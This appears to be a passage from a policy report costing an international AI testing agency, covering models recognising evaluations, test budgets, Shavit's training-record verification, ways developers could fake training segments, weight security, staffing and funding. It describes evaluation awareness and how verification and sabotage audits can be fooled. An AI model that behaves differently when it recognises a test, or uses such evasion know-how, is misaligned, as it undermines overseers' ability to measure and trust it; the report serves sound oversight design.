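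### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can spoil a test even if the model has no hidden behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest was its best at telling the records apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

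Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. This does not show that models think about it unprompted or act differently. A laboratory can still use the measurement to compare its tests. If a model easily recognises one test but not another, the laboratory should trust the second more and rewrite the first.

Some models' conversations look more natural than others', so 11% of the variation in the scores came from which model had written the real-use records. The set of questions that worked best for one model could also work badly for another. The laboratory would therefore need real conversations with models from the same family as the one it was testing, and only the developer has many of those. A legal right to a random, anonymised sample would solve this, though privacy law might limit it.

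### How many attempts to pay for

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the cost of running a hard test. The test has 68 unsolved mathematical problems, and a model may use up to $300 and 72 hours on each. One attempt at all of them therefore costs at most $20,400. The actual cost was roughly $20,000, because most attempts fail and use up their budget.

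An agency would be more interested in cyberattacks or biology than in mathematics, but tests that let a model work for hours on hard problems could cost about as much. On that assumption:

- Twenty such test suites on 40 models come to 800 runs a year, or about $16 million.
- Ten attempts at every problem raise the cost to about $163 million.

Testing a model once on each problem is cheap but often misleading. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run. Epoch then tried again with larger budgets, spending more than $220,000 in all, and found that the model could solve three more. It solved two of those three only once in three attempts. If a model succeeds a third of the time, the chance of seeing no success is 67% with one attempt, 20% with four, and less than 2% with ten.

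The budget for each attempt also mattered. All the successful attempts at the other three problems cost more than $300, and one cost $1,384. A laboratory that capped each attempt at $300 might have repeated the test many times and still concluded that the model could not solve these problems. This would be a serious mistake if the ability were dangerous, since an attacker might well be willing to spend $1,384.

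Epoch makes four attempts at each problem in another of its tests, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Four attempts at everything would cost the agency $65 million. A better plan might be to run all 20 suites once, then repeat the four that matter most for each model ten more times. This would cost about $49 million, with most of the money spent where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

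The laboratory would also need a steady supply of new tests. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by people or by AI, although all had been open in August. Once a solution is public, later models may have been trained on it. Secret tests stay useful longer, but AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that even those can become too easy for models within a year.

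### Checking how a developer trained a model

Testing shows what a model can do, but some proposed treaties would also limit how developers train models, for instance by capping computing power. Inspectors cannot tell from the finished weights whether a developer kept to such limits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check this from training records.

Shavit's scheme has five steps:

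1. Governments keep a register of who owns every advanced AI chip, starting from the few factories that make them.
2. Software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of the copy.
3. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and read the fingerprints. For each one, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it.
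5. Inspectors check the transcript by repeating short segments of the training. They start from one checkpoint, train on the listed data, and see whether they arrive close enough to the next.

The developer doesn't have to show inspectors its secrets. At first, it hands over only fingerprints of the training transcript. The repeated training runs on a trusted cluster with no outside connection, and the inspectors learn whether the check succeeded and whether the original training broke the rules.

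Repeating a whole run would be far too expensive. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it reaches 40% of that in practice, it does about 10²¹ operations in 30 days. Repeating the run in a month would take about 480,000 chips and cost around $690 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Repeating 1% of it would take about 4,800 chips, slightly fewer than Britain's Isambard-AI has, and cost about $7 million.

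A 1% sample catches large lies well and small ones badly. Imagine that inspectors divide the run into 10,000 segments and repeat 100, chosen at random:

| False segments | Chance of repeating at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 1 | 1% |

A developer may need to fake only one segment of a training run to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could "glue" parts of two runs together and present them as one, so that every segment is genuine except the join. They suggest applying tests that need little computing to all the segments, since a join would probably look odd even if the tester didn't repeat it in full. The accounts of chip use they propose would also limit how much computing the developer could secretly spend on a convincing fake. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts from chips that would make such accounts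 possible without revealing what each job was.

Shavit based step 5 on an existing method for proving that somebody had trained a model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool that method, and Shavit acknowledged that a reliable version did not exist yet. This was partly because rounding makes two repetitions of the same training drift apart, so inspectors had to accept an approximate match, which leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya's results suggest that better records could remove much of that room, but those experiments covered running models, not training them.

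It helps inspectors if companies have to commit to their records and data early. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer commits to its whole record before it learns which parts a committee will repeat, and it gets paid only if every chosen part passes. Shavit would also have developers commit to their data before training starts. That works less well for reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on for some of their most important training, because the model produces much of its training data as it goes along.

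Many existing chips lack the security features that step 2 needs, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that logging weights on chips was one to five years away. Once logging worked, inspections might need few people. Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with 10 million advanced chips. By the same formula, catching a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five inspectors, because larger runs use more chips and a random sample is more likely to include one of them.

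Even complete and genuine records can be hard to interpret. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a researcher carry out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then sabotage them in 12 further versions. Twenty-five auditors examined the full records of one version at a time, with 90 minutes of working time, help from AI and unlimited computing power to repeat experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, not clearly better than guessing, and they fully identified the sabotage only 17% of the time. The best AI auditor on this measure, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.73 and 32%, although it could not run experiments.

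These auditors were looking for sabotaged research, which is harder to spot than a breach of a computing limit. But an agency might want to know whether a developer's own safety tests were honest, and for that purpose the result is discouraging. If 1% of studies were sabotaged, auditors this accurate who checked 1,000 studies would flag about 5 of the 10 sabotaged ones and more than 300 good ones. A single human audit scored 22% on average for identifying the sabotage, with half marks for a partial answer, while the combined findings of all three to six audits of the same record scored 47%. Somebody would still have to pick the right answers out of all the suggestions.

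### Guarding the weights and the staff

A laboratory that held the best models of ten competing companies would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The developers will raise this objection first, and it is a valid one. The laboratory could limit some of the damage by sending out its results through a very slow link and having no other outgoing connection. At one megabit per second, copying 1,050 GB takes 97 days. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying storage devices out of the building.

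The laboratory could hold fewer models at once by deleting each model's weights after the test and keeping only the fingerprint. But it could not then repeat the test if someone disputed the result a year later. It might instead store an encrypted copy that opens only with two keys, one held by the developer. A treaty would have to oblige the developer to use its key, because otherwise the developer could block a second test.

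Charnock and colleagues list security measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, escorts for visitors, and rooms where people may read documents but not remove them. They also note that an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. A separate team for each developer would reduce this risk. The people who compare the teams' results should see the scores but not the models' designs.

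Staffing depends mostly on how much attention each developer gets. Apollo is spending two person-years on its assessment at OpenAI, and the same effort at ten developers would occupy 20 people. Another 80 might build tests and reference models, run the computers, check training records, guard the weights and supervise the national institutes. This total of 100 is a guess, but AISI had more than 30 researchers in its technical team six months after its founding.

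Those 100 people would cost $13 million a year at $130,000 each, the top of the range for IAEA and OPCW inspectors, and $50 million at $500,000, where the pay of senior engineers at frontier developers begins. An assumed average of $300,000 gives $30 million. That average would be extraordinary for an international organisation, and governments might refuse to approve it. The agency could limit market-rate pay to the few jobs that need experience of frontier models, or ask national institutes to lend staff, but people on loan may feel loyal to the government they will return to.

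Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Departing staff will accept a ban on working for developers more readily if they are paid during it. If 15 of the 100 staff left each year and each received half of a $300,000 salary for 12 months, this would cost about $2.3 million a year, a small price for removing one of the developers' best ways to influence the laboratory. Recruits from a developer could start at once, provided they did not test their former employer's models.

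### What to own and what to share

The agency needs to own the parts of the work that would let someone else determine the result, and these are mostly cheap. The expensive computing can be shared:

| Function | Who should control it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing model versions, tests and training segments | Agency | Whoever chooses can avoid the awkward ones |
| Secret tests and reference models | Agency, with parts built by several institutes | A developer that knew them could train its model to pass |
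| Fingerprints and custody records | Agency, with copies for member states | Nobody else should be able to alter them |
| About 12 servers for disputed results | Agency | It needs to repeat any test without asking permission |
| Interpreting and publishing results | Agency | Governments and developers have an interest in the outcome |
| Routine testing | National institutes or assigned auditors | The agency can repeat a sample |
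| Large cluster for repeating training | Shared, with joint guards | The agency would use it for only part of the year |
| Inspecting chips | Shared with national regulators | Mixed teams can check each other |

Whether the agency should share the large cluster or own it depends on how often it would use it. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, so a cluster of 4,800 chips might cost about £200 million, or £40 million a year if the chips last five years. Renting the same number for five one-month checks a year would cost about $35 million, and the agency would have no chips to replace. Renting from a cloud company that also develops AI would mean the testing was no longer independent. A national supercomputer might work if the host country let the agency and the developer guard the machines together during a check.

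On these assumptions, the yearly cost would be:

| Estimated cost ($ million a year) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suites on 40 models | 16.3 | 49.0 | 163.2 |
| Repeating 1% of large training runs | 6.9 | 34.6 | 69.1 |
| 100 staff | 13.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Agency's own servers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 38.7 | 116.1 | 284.8 |

The low estimate covers one attempt per problem and one training check. The middle estimate covers five training checks and repeated runs of the four most important suites. The high estimate covers ten attempts at every problem and ten training checks. None includes the building, its security or replacing the shared cluster. The middle estimate is roughly nine times what the IAEA spends on its analytical services, and the difference would probably grow, since models keep getting larger and their tests longer. If national institutes paid for the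 routine tests, the agency's own share of the middle estimate would fall to less than $70 million.

### Who should pay

Developers already pay for some of the tests that measure their models. OpenAI funded the first four tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known set of mathematical problems. Epoch developed a later set, Open Problems, independently and owns it alone, but it sells access to the programs that check the answers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. There's no sign that this has distorted any result, but it shows how few customers there are for such work and how easily a test maker could come to depend on one of them.

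An agency could still take money from developers if they could not choose the amount or attach conditions. A levy set by the treaty as a share of revenue would meet that requirement. For companies with a combined revenue of $100 billion, the middle cost estimate comes to about 0.12% of revenue. The money should go to the agency as a whole, and a developer's payment should not depend on how many tests its models need, because the developer would then have a reason to argue for fewer. The ban on voluntary payments from developers should also cover free chips, cloud computing and borrowed engineers.

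Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The agency's staff should follow the same disclosure rules and declare any shares they own in developers.

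Government contributions would need limits too. If no member could pay more than 20% of the budget and the agency kept a reserve worth half a year's spending, the reserve would cover the gap for two and a half years after one of the largest payers stopped paying. The IAEA gets 45% of its budget from two members and hopes for a reserve of one month. The United States and China might dislike a cap that also limited their influence. If each paid 20%, other members would have to provide the remaining 60%, about $70 million a year on the middle estimate before any levy.

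Gifts from governments would be useful for buildings and new equipment, but the running costs should come from dues and the levy. The treaty could require donors to give to a common fund, so that no donor could pay for testing a rival's models but not its own. It should also budget from the start for replacing the chips. Otherwise, the donor who supplied the first cluster could decide, about five years later, whether the laboratory got a second one.
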